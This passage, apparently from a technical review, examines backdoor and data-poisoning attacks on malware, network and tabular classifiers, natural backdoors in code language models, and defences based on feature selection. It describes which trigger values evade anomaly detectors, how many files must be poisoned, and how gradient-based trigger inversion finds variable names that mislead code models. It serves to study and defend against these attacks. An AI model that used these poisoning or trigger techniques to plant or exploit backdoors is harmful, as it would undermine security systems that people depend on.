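The Windows triggers used influential features but set them to atypical values. The most effective attacks used either each feature's rarest value or values that gave little evidence for either class. Once a trigger included three or four such features, no clean file had the same combination. The attacks might therefore have succeeded as much because the combination was absent from clean files as because the features were important. The comparison included no triggers made from unimportant features, so it can't separate these two explanations.

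Severi and colleagues also built triggers from values that occur together in harmless files. These were less effective against LightGBM but much harder to find. They tested Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest, on 6,000 poisoned files. When it examined only the 32 most important features, it found all the poisoned files if the trigger used unusual values, but only 204 if the trigger used values that occur together in harmless files. When it examined all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. But a defender who searches only the important features could miss a trigger placed elsewhere.

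### Triggers in sparse regions

Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, argued that importance is the wrong thing to look for. Many malware features can take a huge range of values, but nearly all files use a small part of it. The researchers measured this concentration with the variation ratio,

$$VR = 1 - \frac{f_m}{N},$$

where $f_m$ is the number of examples with the most common value and $N$ is the total number of examples. The office's mail-program code has a ratio of 0, and a column that is zero in 95% of files has a ratio of 0.05. A low ratio does not imply low importance, since a value found in only 1% of files could be a strong sign of malware.

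They compared triggers in sparse regions with the earlier influential ones, using the same method to choose which harmless files to poison. The table gives attack success rates against a neural network trained on EMBER.

| Trigger | 4 features, 30 files poisoned | 4 features, 300 files | 16 features, 30 files | 16 features, 300 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential features, values with little evidence | 39.6% | 85.0% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
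| Influential features, rarest values | 51.3% | 89.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Sparse regions | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

Thirty files are 0.005% of the labelled training set. The sparse trigger had a large advantage when the attacker could change few features and poison few files, but almost none with 16 features and 300 files.

On Android apps, some of the influential triggers with 32 features got 87–99% of malware past the network without any poisoning, so much of their success came from evasion rather than the backdoor. The sparse trigger had almost no effect on the clean network, but succeeded more than 99% of the time after ten apps were poisoned. With only four features, it needed about 1,000 poisoned apps to become reliable. Android features in this dataset are either present or absent, so a trigger can't use extreme values and has to combine several rare features instead.

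Tian and colleagues also tested a defence that removes sparse regions of the data without removing whole features. For the Windows data, they capped extreme values and merged ranges with few samples into neighbouring ones. Clean accuracy fell from about 99.3% to 99.2%, and a small number of poisoned files was no longer enough to create a working backdoor. However, an attacker who knew about the defence and poisoned more than 2,000 files could still get most triggered malware past the classifier.

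Each Android feature is either present or absent, and merging those two values would erase the feature, so the researchers instead deleted features found in fewer than 1% of apps. This left 968 of the 1,507 features with almost no loss of accuracy, but made the classifier only modestly harder to attack. An attacker could still build a trigger from the sparsest features that remained.

### Loans and other tables

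The clearest result in favour of neglected features comes from a study of federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the status of loans from 91 features. Three attackers each planted two features of a six-feature trigger and changed the labels of the loans they poisoned. One version of the trigger used six of the least important features, such as counts of bankruptcies and tax liens, and the other used six of the most important, such as the outstanding principal.

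Twenty training rounds after the attack, the low-importance trigger still worked 85.72% of the time and the high-importance trigger never did. Honest participants kept training the model during those rounds. Their updates probably overwrote the backdoor in the high-importance payment features, which they needed for ordinary predictions, but left the low-importance features alone.

But the neglected columns were probably sparse too, because most borrowers have no bankruptcies or tax liens. The attackers also set these columns slightly above their highest clean values. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of low importance from the effect of an unusual value.

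Xie and colleagues also compared feature importance, measured as weight multiplied by input value, in the clean and poisoned models. In the clean model, the six neglected features scored between 8 and 32 out of 100. In the poisoned model, they scored between 8 and 34 on clean loans, but between 91 and 98 on loans with the trigger. A defender who ranked features on clean data would have seen nothing wrong, but deleting the lowest-ranked features would still have removed the trigger.

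Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, pointed out that this comparison has only two data points. They tested numerical features one at a time on four real datasets and one synthetic one, using three neural networks designed for tables. The trigger value exceeded the feature's maximum by 10% of its range, and the attacker changed the labels.

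With 3% of the data poisoned, almost every feature tested as a trigger gave a success rate near 100%. Importance could matter only at lower rates, where the worst feature sometimes needed at least twenty times as much poisoned data as the best. Even at those rates, a feature's importance to the model had no consistent relationship with its effectiveness as a trigger. More important features worked better on a particle-physics dataset and on the synthetic data. On the loan data, less important features often worked better in two of the three networks, and the data on forests and astronomical objects showed no clear pattern.

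The shape of a feature's distribution helps explain the differences. Features with most values in a narrow peak made good triggers, while features with evenly spread values made poor ones. For example, a feature spread evenly from 0 to 100 has a standard deviation of about 29, so a trigger value of 110 is only about 2 standard deviations from the average. If another feature has the same range and average but a standard deviation of 2, the same trigger value is 30 standard deviations away. The network receives standardised inputs, so the second trigger is a much stronger signal. This agrees with the theorem that favours directions of least variance. In the synthetic data, where all the features had similar distributions, using important features did help the attacker.

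*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts categories such as occupation into numbers, so that an optimisation program can adjust every column together without the attacker ranking features. The program keeps the poisoned records close to common values. On census data with 2% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded 93–99.6% of the time across four models. The earlier method of Pleiter and colleagues, which gives three important numerical features their most common values, succeeded only 2–19% of the time.

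A much cruder trigger, with random values in about 8% of the features, succeeded at least 87% of the time on three of the four models and 53% on the fourth. Choosing important features was not enough to make the common values work. The census data have only five numerical columns, so those values may often occur together in genuine records, whose correct labels would contradict the backdoor. All the methods worked almost perfectly on the three largest datasets, so only the smaller datasets can show much difference between them.

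### Keeping the features and changing the values

Most of these studies changed both the features and their values, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of 17 features from the EMBER 2018 data and varied only the trigger's values. The study poisoned 1% of the training files and again targeted LightGBM.

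| Trigger values | Success, random harmless files | Success, malware-like harmless files | Poisoned malware-like files found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 77.7% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 95th percentile | 45.6% | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Typical of harmless files | 5.8% | 42.7% | 0% |

The middle columns differ in which harmless files the attacker poisoned, and the last column shows how many of the poisoned files Isolation Forest found. With randomly chosen files, changing only the values raised the success rate from 6% to 78%. The rarest values were the most effective, but Isolation Forest found every file that contained them. Values at the 95th percentile were nearly as effective when the attacker poisoned malware-like files, and were much harder to detect.

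Tian and colleagues found a similar effect when they used only 16 Windows features that can be edited in real files. Against a neural network, triggers with values from sparse regions worked better than competing triggers, even when both used the same features.

On this evidence, a column's importance is a poor guide to whether an attacker can exploit it. Deleting low-importance columns would remove some that hide triggers well, such as the mail-program code, but it would leave influential columns with a long tail of rare values and might discard harmless columns with evenly spread values. Limiting a column's permitted range can help when the column is worth keeping.

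### Labels and types of model

Which features work also depends on whether the attacker can change labels. False labels, as in the loan attack, push the model to use any column that predicts them, even one it previously ignored. Correctly labelled poison does less to push the model towards new columns, so influential features have an advantage because the model already uses them.

An attacker can reduce this advantage by poisoning unusual examples, such as harmless notices that read like spam in the office's case. These notices are correctly labeled harmless, but their wording suggests spam, so the filter is more likely to learn to rely on the mail-program code. On the newer EMBER 2024 data, Utomo and colleagues found that poisoning malware-like harmless files instead of random ones raised the success rate of the rarest values from 16% to 99%. In the most extreme case Tian and colleagues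 reported, one well-chosen file was enough to let all triggered malware past the Windows network.

In some of the tests by Pleiter and colleagues, attacks still needed fewer examples when the labels were changed. On the forest data, one network learned the backdoor from 37 examples with changed labels but needed 121 with correct labels.

Trees and neural networks also respond differently to extreme values. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, so a value far outside the normal range can have a large effect. A tree only tests whether a value is above a threshold, so a value slightly above it counts the same as one far above it. This may be why sparse triggers lost their advantage when Tian and colleagues designed them on a neural network and used them against LightGBM or a random forest. The attacker in those tests also used the wrong model to choose which files to poison, so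 the type of model may not be the only cause. Rare values still worked best against LightGBM in several of Utomo and colleagues' tests, which suggests that trees are less sensitive than neural networks to how extreme a value is, but no less sensitive to whether it also appears in clean data.

### What an attacker can change in a real file or packet

A trigger that works when an attacker edits a table of feature values may be impossible to put into a working program. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which compresses long lists of items such as text strings into a fixed set of numbers that an attacker can't easily control. Severi and colleagues excluded these features, which left 35, and then excluded those affected by several other features, which left 17.

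When they could change only these 17 features and poisoned 1% of the training data, their best attack on LightGBM succeeded about 44% of the time, compared with more than 97% when they could change any feature. Doubling the amount of poisoned data brought the success rate back to a comparable level. Of the malware files they managed to alter, 61–66% still worked as designed. Android apps were easier to alter, and all 200 apps that Tian and colleagues modified still worked. Utomo and colleagues changed only the feature tables, so their attacks may succeed less often on real programs.

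Attackers face different limits with network traffic. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues assumed that an attacker can add connections but can't change or remove existing ones. For example, the attacker can raise the total number of bytes a classifier sees in a 30-second window but can't lower it. Within these limits, attacks that used important features could work with as little as 0.1% of the training data poisoned. Spelter and colleagues edited flow features directly and found that triggers in packet rates needed much more poisoned data than triggers in timing features.

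An attacker who can edit only a few columns has to use them, whether or not the model relies on them. The Windows classifier has 17 such columns, and deleting the other 2,334 would leave all 17 available for a trigger.

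## Can a classifier have a backdoor that nobody planted?

A classifier can acquire a backdoor by accident if its training data contain a misleading pattern that an attacker can reproduce. For example, the office's spam filter was trained on spam that arrived at night, so it may have learned to treat messages sent during the day as legitimate. If so, a spammer who discovers this can get past the filter by scheduling the next batch for 10 a.m., without touching the training data.

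Strictly speaking, this is evasion, because the spammer changes the inputs of an untampered model. But many evasion attacks need a new calculation for each input, whereas sending at 10 a.m. could help any spam message, as a planted trigger would. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses the term *natural backdoor* for a weakness of this kind in a model trained normally on clean data, and reports natural counterparts for most types of planted backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, and warned that such weaknesses make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) uses the term differently, for backdoors whose triggers are everyday objects already present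 in photographs but whose training data are still poisoned.

### Which shortcuts an attacker can use

Many shortcuts do no harm beyond making a model less accurate when conditions change. A medical classifier that relies on hospital identifiers will do badly at a new hospital, but patients have no reason to forge an identifier and probably couldn't. An attacker can exploit a shortcut only if they can set the feature without defeating the purpose of the attack, and if doing so produces the answer they want.

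| | Source of the misleading correlation | Can an attacker set the feature? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortcut | accident | no | hospital identifier |
| Natural backdoor | accident | yes | time of sending |
| Planted backdoor | poisoning | yes | mail-program code 88 |

A natural trigger has to come from values already in the training data, whereas a planted one can be a value that hardly ever occurs in clean data. The values behind a natural trigger may cause visible errors when conditions change. The mail-program code never varied in the office's clean mail, so it could not have become a natural backdoor.

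### How common these accidents are in security research

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers published over the previous decade at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three of them, and six (20%) had spurious correlations. The true share with spurious correlations may be higher, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and often couldn't check papers that didn't try to explain their models' decisions.

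One of their case studies examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of apps drawn at random from it come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus programs flag as malicious come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples harmless and malicious apps without considering their origin will therefore take most of the harmless ones from Google Play and most of the malicious ones from Chinese markets.

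To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play and trained the same kinds of classifier. With the widely used Drebin feature set, the share of malware detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. With another feature set, Opseqs, it fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Overall accuracy with Drebin fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by ten to one.

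Malware on Google Play may be harder to detect, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop. But the classifier's weights also suggest a shortcut, since the address "play.google.com" was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. Malware authors can easily add a web address to an app, so this is a plausible natural backdoor. Arp and colleagues did not test whether adding the address alone would change a decision.

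In another case study, Arp and colleagues examined classifiers that identify a program's author from its code. The data came from a programming contest in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Many contestants had pasted the same personal template into every solution, including code they never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test programs, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training programs and retrained the classifiers, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original level. The programs evidently contained other good clues to their authors, but the classifiers had relied on them much less when the templates were available.

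The problem has continued with newer methods. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) looked for nine mistakes, including spurious correlations, in 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that used or studied large language models. Every paper contained at least one mistake, each mistake appeared in several papers, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances.

### Two shortcuts in network classifiers

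A shortcut is easier to spot if someone can read the model's rules. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee that approximates any classifier with a small decision tree. It works as follows:

1. Trustee runs the classifier on its training inputs and records the answers.
2. It trains a decision tree to predict those answers from a random sample of the inputs, typically 30%.
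3. It finds inputs on which the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the data with the classifier's answers, and trains another tree. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree that best matches the classifier.
4. It prunes this tree to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
5. It repeats the whole process about ten times and chooses the tree that agrees most often with the others.

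The tree's *fidelity* measures how closely its answers match the classifier's, whether or not those answers are correct. Someone who knows the field then has to judge whether the tree's rules make sense.

Jacobs and colleagues first applied Trustee to a neural network that detects whether traffic is passing through a VPN, a service that encrypts and reroutes a user's connection. The network's input was the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched all the network's classifications by testing only three of those bytes, numbers 43, 47 and 49.

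None of these bytes described VPN use. All the ordinary recordings began with Ethernet headers, which contain the addresses of devices on a local network. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked these headers, so their later fields were in different positions. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 was the internet protocol number, 6 or 17. In ordinary recordings, it was part of a device's address and usually had a higher value.

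Jacobs and colleagues then changed these bytes in the VPN samples to resemble those in ordinary traffic. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
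| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes had no effect on the network, although the tree would have misclassified every altered VPN sample. The difference in headers affected many bytes at once, so each byte was largely redundant. The tree needed only three of them to predict the network's answers, but the network used many more. A tree with perfect fidelity on recorded data can therefore use different features from the model it imitates. Altering all 128 bytes produces traffic unlike anything real, which might cause errors even in a sound classifier, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

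A VPN user could not easily exploit this shortcut, because the recording equipment determines whether a file includes Ethernet headers. The main danger is that the detector will fail on traffic recorded differently.

The second classifier, a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 to recognise 13 attacks, had a weakness that an attacker could use. One of the attacks was Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. Trustee's tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest response. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed attacks almost as well. This time was long because the person who recorded the attacks left each connection open between messages.

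The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest missed all 1,000, and its F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1 to 0. An attacker could make the same change without losing any of the stolen data.

The original perfect score was weak evidence of quality because the test data contained only three Heartbleed examples. The new attacks had large responses like the original ones, so the tree's response-size rule would still have caught them. The forest must have depended on timing more than the tree indicated.

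Jacobs and colleagues also examined an intrusion detector with 4,480 features, one for each bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets. Like the detectors of Bachl and colleagues, it relied on TTL, and when the researchers removed those bits, it relied on other shortcuts. They blamed the huge number of features combined with traffic that had too little variety. Suppose one machine sends all the attacks, ten others send all the normal traffic, and each machine's header bits are set at random and never change. A given bit separates the attacker from all ten other machines with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. With 40 such bits, a perfect shortcut would be unlikely, but with 4,480, there would be about four on average. This is only an illustration, because real header bits are not independent.

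These examples can't show how common the problem is. Jacobs and colleagues could study only the few models whose code and data were public, and they describe their cases as unrepresentative.

### Natural backdoors in models of program code

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for natural backdoors in language models that process program code. In one task, a model classifies a function as defective or not. Renaming a variable everywhere it appears doesn't change what a program does, so a name that made the model miss a defect would be a convenient trigger for an attacker.

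The researchers looked for such names with *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from the desired answer. For a model $f$ and a target answer $y$, it searches for the name $t$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x \oplus t),\, y\big)\right].$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the code $x$ with the new name inserted, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss measured against the answer $y$. The search starts with random tokens (words or word fragments), then uses the model's gradients to suggest replacements that reduce the average loss over many pieces of code.

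The table gives success rates for three models. Each range covers several target answers, such as a code summary with "open" changed to "close".

| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 18–57% | 3–10% | 62–74% |
| Summarising code | 1–10% | 7–22% | 1–5% |
| Repairing code | 2–9% | 1–6% | 1–4% |

Planted backdoors succeeded almost every time against the same three models at defect detection. The natural ones were weaker, and only a few seem strong enough for reliable attacks. The high success rates for defect detection are also less surprising because the models were right only 60–66% of the time without an attack, so many of their answers may have been close to the decision boundary and easy to change.

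Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who can query a model but not inspect it. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5's code summaries, found triggers in the small model and tried them on GPT-3.5. One trigger worked 12% of the time, but two others failed. All the models in the study are smaller or older than the leading coding models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to those.

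The researchers traced the triggers to uneven patterns in the training data. They called a token biased if the share of its occurrences that accompanied the target answer was more than three standard deviations above the average. In the code-search and summarisation tasks, every trigger they examined contained at least one biased token. They then removed tokens from the triggers one at a time. One trigger for searches about files, "align_FN_loads_sam_filename", moved code to an average position 31% of the way down the results. Without "filename", the average position was 41%. Removing the other tokens generally made little difference.

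This is good evidence that the biased tokens help the triggers work, but weaker evidence that biased data caused the weakness. Testing that would require rebalancing the data and training a new model. The five most biased tokens were only slightly better triggers than random ones when used alone, so the combination matters too. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, had little effect on the triggers for defect detection, which is consistent with a cause in the data but doesn't identify one.

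The label "spurious" is also debatable here. Code with a variable called "filename" may well be relevant to a search about files, so ranking it higher has some justification. In the defect-detection task, one trigger was "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice", and the word "Choice" never appears in that task's dataset. This makes it less clear that the trigger comes from patterns in the training data, which is how Chen and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from artificially optimised disturbances.

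### Why the data alone can't reveal who made a trigger

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot in general distinguish planted triggers from natural features by examining the training data.

The office's mail illustrates their argument. In the earlier attack, a spammer used a stolen account to label 100 sales messages with code 88 as legitimate. Suppose instead that several departments had sent 100 real advertisements for staff discounts, using newsletter software that writes code 88. The two training sets could be identical. Any method that examines only the data would then give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. Training on either set would also produce the same filter, which a spammer could exploit by setting the code to 88.

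To support the argument, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some pictures of cats without changing the labels. A classifier trained on these pictures became more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when a hat was added to it. The poisoned pictures looked fairly natural, and a collection that nobody had tampered with might also have contained many cats in hats. They found a natural equivalent in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the unaltered data label the picture "tennis ball".

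Existing defences avoid the problem by making assumptions, which an attacker can try to violate. Some assume that a trigger is small, but a trigger such as a hat may be large. Others assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, but attackers have designed poisoned examples that blend in with clean ones. A third approach assumes that learning from the poisoned examples doesn't help the model classify clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned examples have correct labels.

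### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Their meaning of strength differs from the numerical size discussed earlier. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on a random part of the data that includes exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the improvement from adding one more:

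$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose there are $p$ poisoned examples and each training run uses a share $\alpha$ of the data, so that it includes about $\alpha p$ of them. The assumption is that the trigger $\phi_p$ is stronger at this point than any other feature found in $p$ examples:

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \geq s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta, \qquad \delta > 0.$$

An effective backdoor must have some strength. A model trained without poisoned examples won't give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and a model trained with all of them usually will, so performance must rise at some point as poisoned examples are added. Any stronger feature would make an even better trigger, and the researchers see no reason for a defence to remove the planted one first.

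To use the assumption, a defender must know how training examples affect one another. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and used the results to estimate how much including one example improved performance on another. A model learns the same rule from every poisoned example, so including one improves performance on the rest. The defender therefore searches for the group of examples with the greatest influence on one another, after correcting for their influence on the data as a whole. If the estimates are accurate and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than other features, the best group of the right size is provably the poisoned set.

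Finding the best group exactly is too slow, and the defender doesn't know its size. The researchers instead started with random groups of various sizes and swapped examples in and out as long as this improved the result. They then removed the examples that appeared most often in the final groups, usually 10% of the data, and trained a new model.

They tested the defence in eight experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1.5–10% of the data poisoned. Before the defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%, depending on the attack. Afterwards, it was 83–85% in every case. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6–3.3 percentage points. Training 100,000 models takes a lot of computation, even for such small pictures. The tests did not include malware or network traffic.

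The assumption failed in one of the experiments, where 5% of the data was poisoned. A random half of the data contained enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the trigger, so adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the attack was very effective. The researchers measured how well their strength estimates separated poisoned from clean examples, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score was 61 when each model trained on a random half of the data, but 99 when each trained on only 30%. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned may have to try several subset sizes.

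A useful but rare feature could also be the strongest one. In an example from Khaddaj and colleagues, adding a single picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Their method might mistake such pictures for poison and delete them. The Heartbleed attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 are few and similar, so the method might delete them too, leaving a detector unable to recognise that attack.

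The method would probably miss the office's natural backdoor. Thousands of the training messages arrived at night, so adding one more would hardly change the filter, and sending time would not look like a strong feature. Someone who knew how the office had collected its mail could find the problem much more easily.

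## How are features chosen for removal, and does it help?

Someone who knows a dataset's history can sometimes spot a bad feature before training. But designers usually choose features by algorithm, mostly to save time and memory. The Android dataset Drebin, for example, describes each app with about 550,000 features, which is too many for most neural networks. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) kept only the features most strongly associated with the label. A model with 500 features did as well as one with 1,000, recognising 99.6% of harmless apps and 89.2% of malware.

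A cut of that size deletes more than 99.9% of the columns. The method determines whether it deletes the ones an attacker could use. The table shows which of the four properties from the office's spam filter each common practice can detect.

| Practice | Redundant | Irrelevant | Spurious | Easy for an attacker to set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | sometimes | usually | if the expert knows how people collected the data | yes |
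| Ranking features singly | no | yes | no | no |
| Retraining on subsets | yes | yes | no | no |
| Penalising weights | usually | yes | no | no |
| Counting manipulation costs | no | not reliably | no | only if the model uses the feature |

### Reviewing features by hand

An expert can ask whether each feature bears on the task and who can set it. The office's mail-program code has no bearing on whether a message is spam, and any sender can change it, so the expert should remove it. Senders also control the wording, but the filter can't work without it. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study of insurance data, similarly suggests removing features that an attacker can control if they add little or nothing to performance.

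*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* removed port numbers and DNS query numbers from a table of network flows before training, on the grounds that they identified a particular connection without describing what it did. Removing destination ports is debatable, since they often indicate which service a flow was using.

Expert review fails when the problem isn't visible in the list of features. The VPN detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined had learned which recordings lacked Ethernet headers, and nobody would guess that from a list of byte positions. Experts also can't review hashed features, like most of those in EMBER, because the features have no readable meaning.

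A designer can also choose which features to remove based on what the attacker wants. Malware authors want malicious files to pass as harmless, rarely the reverse. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) therefore suggested removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour. This would have blocked one of the backdoors in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), whose trigger consisted of the features most typical of harmless apps and succeeded 99.98% of the time. But an attacker who can poison the training data can teach the model to treat some other feature as a sign of harmlessness.

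### Ranking features one at a time

The simplest algorithms, called filter methods, score each feature separately and keep the highest scores. A common score is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which measures in bits how much a feature reveals about the label. Designers still use it. *AI-Driven Rule-Based Feature Scoring for Explainable and Adversarially Robust Android Malware Detection* (2026) starts with about 40,000 features from 9,000 apps and uses mutual information to reduce them.

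Suppose half of the office's training messages are spam, and the time of sending indicates the right label for 95% of all the messages. The time of sending then carries about 0.71 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. The mail-program code carries none in clean data, and only about 0.01 bits after the spammer adds 100 poisoned messages, bringing the total to 10,000. A designer who keeps only features above 0.1 bits will delete the code, which blocks the planted backdoor, but will keep the time of sending, which leaves the natural backdoor in place.

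Ranking also keeps redundant features, because two copies of an informative feature get the same high score. It can discard features that are informative only in combination, like the two inputs in the exclusive-or task.

### Retraining on different subsets

Wrapper methods evaluate features by training the classifier on different subsets of them. In backward elimination, the designer starts with all the features, trains a model without each one in turn, and permanently removes the feature whose absence reduces performance least. The designer repeats this until the chosen number of features remain. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most helpful one each time.

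Backward elimination takes a lot of computation. Going from 114 features to 23 means testing 6,279 subsets. Five-fold cross-validation trains five models for each subset, each on a different part of the data, so the total is about 31,000 models before any tuning.

Wrapper methods detect redundancy because deleting one of two identical columns doesn't change accuracy. But deleting either column has the same effect, so the algorithm may keep the one an attacker can set and discard the one they can't. As the earlier two-input example showed, the classifier then depends entirely on the attacker's value.

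### Penalties that drive weights to zero

Embedded methods select features during training. The best known is Lasso, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the loss:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; C(\mathbf{w}) + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Here $C$ is the average training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight away from zero increases the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit, so the weight stays at exactly zero unless the move reduces the loss faster than that. A penalty on squared weights barely increases near zero, so it shrinks weights without setting them to exactly zero.

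This gives a condition for excluding a rare trigger. Suppose a column is 1 when the mail-program code is 88 and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the training messages have that code. With the logistic loss, changing the column's weight can reduce the average loss by at most 0.01 per unit, because the weight has no effect on the other 99% of messages. Any $\lambda$ above 0.01 therefore keeps the weight at zero. Standardising the column raises this limit to about 0.1. If the filter instead reads the code as an ordinary number, the jump from 12 to 88 raises the limit to 0.76. A strong penalty can exclude a rare trigger, but it also excludes useful features that are equally rare, and an attacker can overcome the penalty by poisoning more messages or using a more extreme value.

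Correlated features are harder to handle. Bao and colleagues note that a squared penalty spreads weight across them, so removing every feature whose weight is below a cut-off may keep or remove the whole group. Lasso tends to keep only one. But with two exact copies, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same Lasso penalty, so again nothing favours the copy that the attacker can't set.

A more basic weakness of ranking, retraining and penalties is that they judge features on data the designer already has. A spurious feature predicts the label just as well in the test portion of that data as in the training portion. The stronger the spurious correlation, the more likely these methods are to keep the feature, which is how TTL came first in three rankings on UNSW-NB15.

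### Counting the cost to an attacker

Some methods also consider how easily an attacker could manipulate the chosen features. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, looked for the set of $m$ features that maximises

$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta).$$

$\theta$ records which features the model may read, $G$ is its accuracy on ordinary data and $S$ is its security. They defined security as the average number of changes that a malicious example needs in order to pass as legitimate:

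$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ malicious}}\left[c(x^*_\theta, x_\theta)\right].$$

Here $x_\theta$ contains only the selected features of $x$, $x^*_\theta$ is the nearest version of it that evades the classifier, and $c$ is the distance between them. For a spam filter that records which words appear, $c$ is the number of words changed.

Like other wrapper methods, the algorithm trains a classifier on each candidate set and measures its accuracy, but it also simulates evasion attacks to estimate $S$. It then divides each $S$ by the largest among the candidates, adds $\lambda$ times the result to the accuracy, and picks the set with the highest total. Suppose one set gives 98% accuracy but lets a spammer evade the classifier by changing one word, while another gives 97% and forces the spammer to change four. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.98 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 1.105 and 0.97 + 0.5 ×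 1 = 1.47, so the algorithm chooses the second set.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a public collection of about 75,000 emails, starting from 500 words. They measured the share of spam caught when the filter misclassified 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, their method and ordinary forward selection performed about equally well. When a simulated spammer changed up to 20 words per message, their method caught significantly more spam than forward selection, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or had only built an imitation of it from 500 messages. But with 20 changes, even the spammer with the imitation could still evade the filter almost every time.

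Their other test used 114 keywords that describe the structure of PDF files. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but can't easily remove them without breaking the file, so the simulated attacks only added keywords. The new method was better on average than ordinary backward elimination, but the results varied a lot, and few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier exactly. The algorithm mostly chose keywords that were more common in malicious files, which an attacker who can only add keywords can't hide. This is in effect the one-sided selection that Bao and colleagues later suggested.

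Simulating attacks is slow, so a faster measure of security would be useful. One candidate was how evenly a linear classifier spreads its weights across features. In theory, the more even the weights, the more features an attacker must change. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between this measure and the number of changes needed.

SecCLS, a selection method for Android malware detectors, avoids simulated attacks during selection. Chen, Hou and Ye (2017), in *SecureDroid*, introduced it, and Chen (2019), in *Intelligent Malware Detection Using File-to-file Relations*, gives the reasoning. An attacker prefers features that strongly influence the classifier and are cheap to change, so a feature's importance to the attacker is

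$$\text{importance}_i \propto \frac{|w_i|}{c_i},$$

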